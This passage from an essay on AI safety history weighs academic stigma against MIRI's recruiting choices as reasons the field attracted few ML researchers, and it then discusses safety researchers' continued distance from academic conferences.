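MIRI was also tiny. Its whole budget of $1 million a year would have employed only ten ML researchers at $100,000 each. A persuasive list of research problems could have had a much larger effect, because other people would have paid for the work, but MIRI would have had to publish it before *Superintelligence* and the January letter, when academics were less willing to read it. So the evidence strongly favours choice over stigma as an explanation of why MIRI employed few ML researchers, but only moderately for the field as a whole.

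### How each cause fed the other

Stigma and safety groups' choices each made the other worse, although these tests treat them as separate. Yudkowsky told the 2013 meeting that much of his strategy came from the experience of the Foresight Institute, which had promoted molecular nanotechnology since the 1980s. He summarized that experience as "Foresight tried academic engagement and it didn't work". He had watched academics reject another unusual idea about future technology and expected them to reject his, which gave him a reason to recruit elsewhere. The more recruits MIRI found among its own readers, the less it needed to learn how academics talked.

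The resulting habits gave academics reason to be suspicious. MIRI's supporters had their own website, vocabulary and measures of prestige. Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky wrote his essays to win converts, an approach that attracted many readers but was likely to put off the sceptical people MIRI most needed. David Krueger, who had defended the alarmists in Bengio's group, later wrote on Less Wrong that claims endorsed there led some established researchers to place its members on "mount stupid", where people know little but are most confident. These researchers were judging what they had read, so their scorn did not come only from ignorance and fashion.

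MIRI's supporters could then take ridicule from outsiders as further proof that academics were irrational, as Karnofsky had complained. Muehlhauser was more careful, telling Steinhardt that he could not tell whether AI scientists who wrote confidently about safety believed what they wrote or were saying what was best for "their funding and social status". But someone who suspects self-interest will give less weight to what those scientists say, even when they are right.

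Because of this feedback, the question of what share of the problem each cause explains may have no single answer. Suppose 100 ML researchers in 2013 were curious about AI risk. Ten would have started work on it if the ridicule had stopped, ten if a safety group had offered them suitable problems, and 50 only if both had happened. The other 30 would have done something else either way. Ending the ridicule first would have brought in ten people, and then offering the problems would have brought in another 60. In the opposite order, the offer would have brought in ten and the end of ridicule 60. Depending on the order, either cause could look responsible for one-seventh or six-sevenths of the missing researchers, so historians would disagree about which mattered more even if they knew all the numbers.

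The example also suggests why progress was so fast after 2015. The January letter, the grants and *Concrete Problems* all came within eighteen months and reduced both obstacles, so together they may have attracted many people whom none of them would have attracted alone.

### The dispute over distance from academia today

Technical safety research now carries little stigma, but many safety researchers still work apart from universities. Celia Ford argued in a late 2025 Transformer article on the field's insularity that safety researchers had built a parallel system with its own funders, training programmes and websites. This system is fast, but fewer outsiders check its results. Some natural language processing researchers complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, did not engage with academic conferences and so kept reinventing existing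 methods.

Slow publication is one reason safety researchers kept their distance from ML conferences. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". In 2023, Krueger listed the usual answers he got when he asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at ML conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write ML papers, or they were busy and nobody wanted to do it. None of these reasons is fear of ridicule, although people might never have learned to write ML papers because reviewers once had no interest in their subject.

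Transformer's readers disagreed about how far the criticism still applied. One said that most participants in the MATS training programme publish at a main conference, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had offered academics £15 million in grants and could fund only half the projects it wanted to support. Another thought most of the criticism was a few years out of date, because the field now recruits well beyond its original circle. But someone who runs a safety programme agreed with Ford that researchers rush to make progress and spend too little time checking their assumptions.

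One reader defended insularity, arguing that fast-moving fields need it and that nobody in universities compares with Newton or Einstein. Einstein is a poor example because, although he was working in a patent office in 1905, he sent his papers that year to *Annalen der Physik*, a leading physics journal, where professors could read them and try to prove him wrong.

This distance has outlasted most of the ridicule, which is modest evidence that some of it was always a choice. But today's researchers have a reason for it that MIRI lacked in 2013. Many of them expect superhuman AI within a few years, and someone who believes that may reasonably decide that three months is too long to wait for reviewers. Yudkowsky and his critics were discussing AI projects that might be 30 years away, which would have left plenty of time for peer review.
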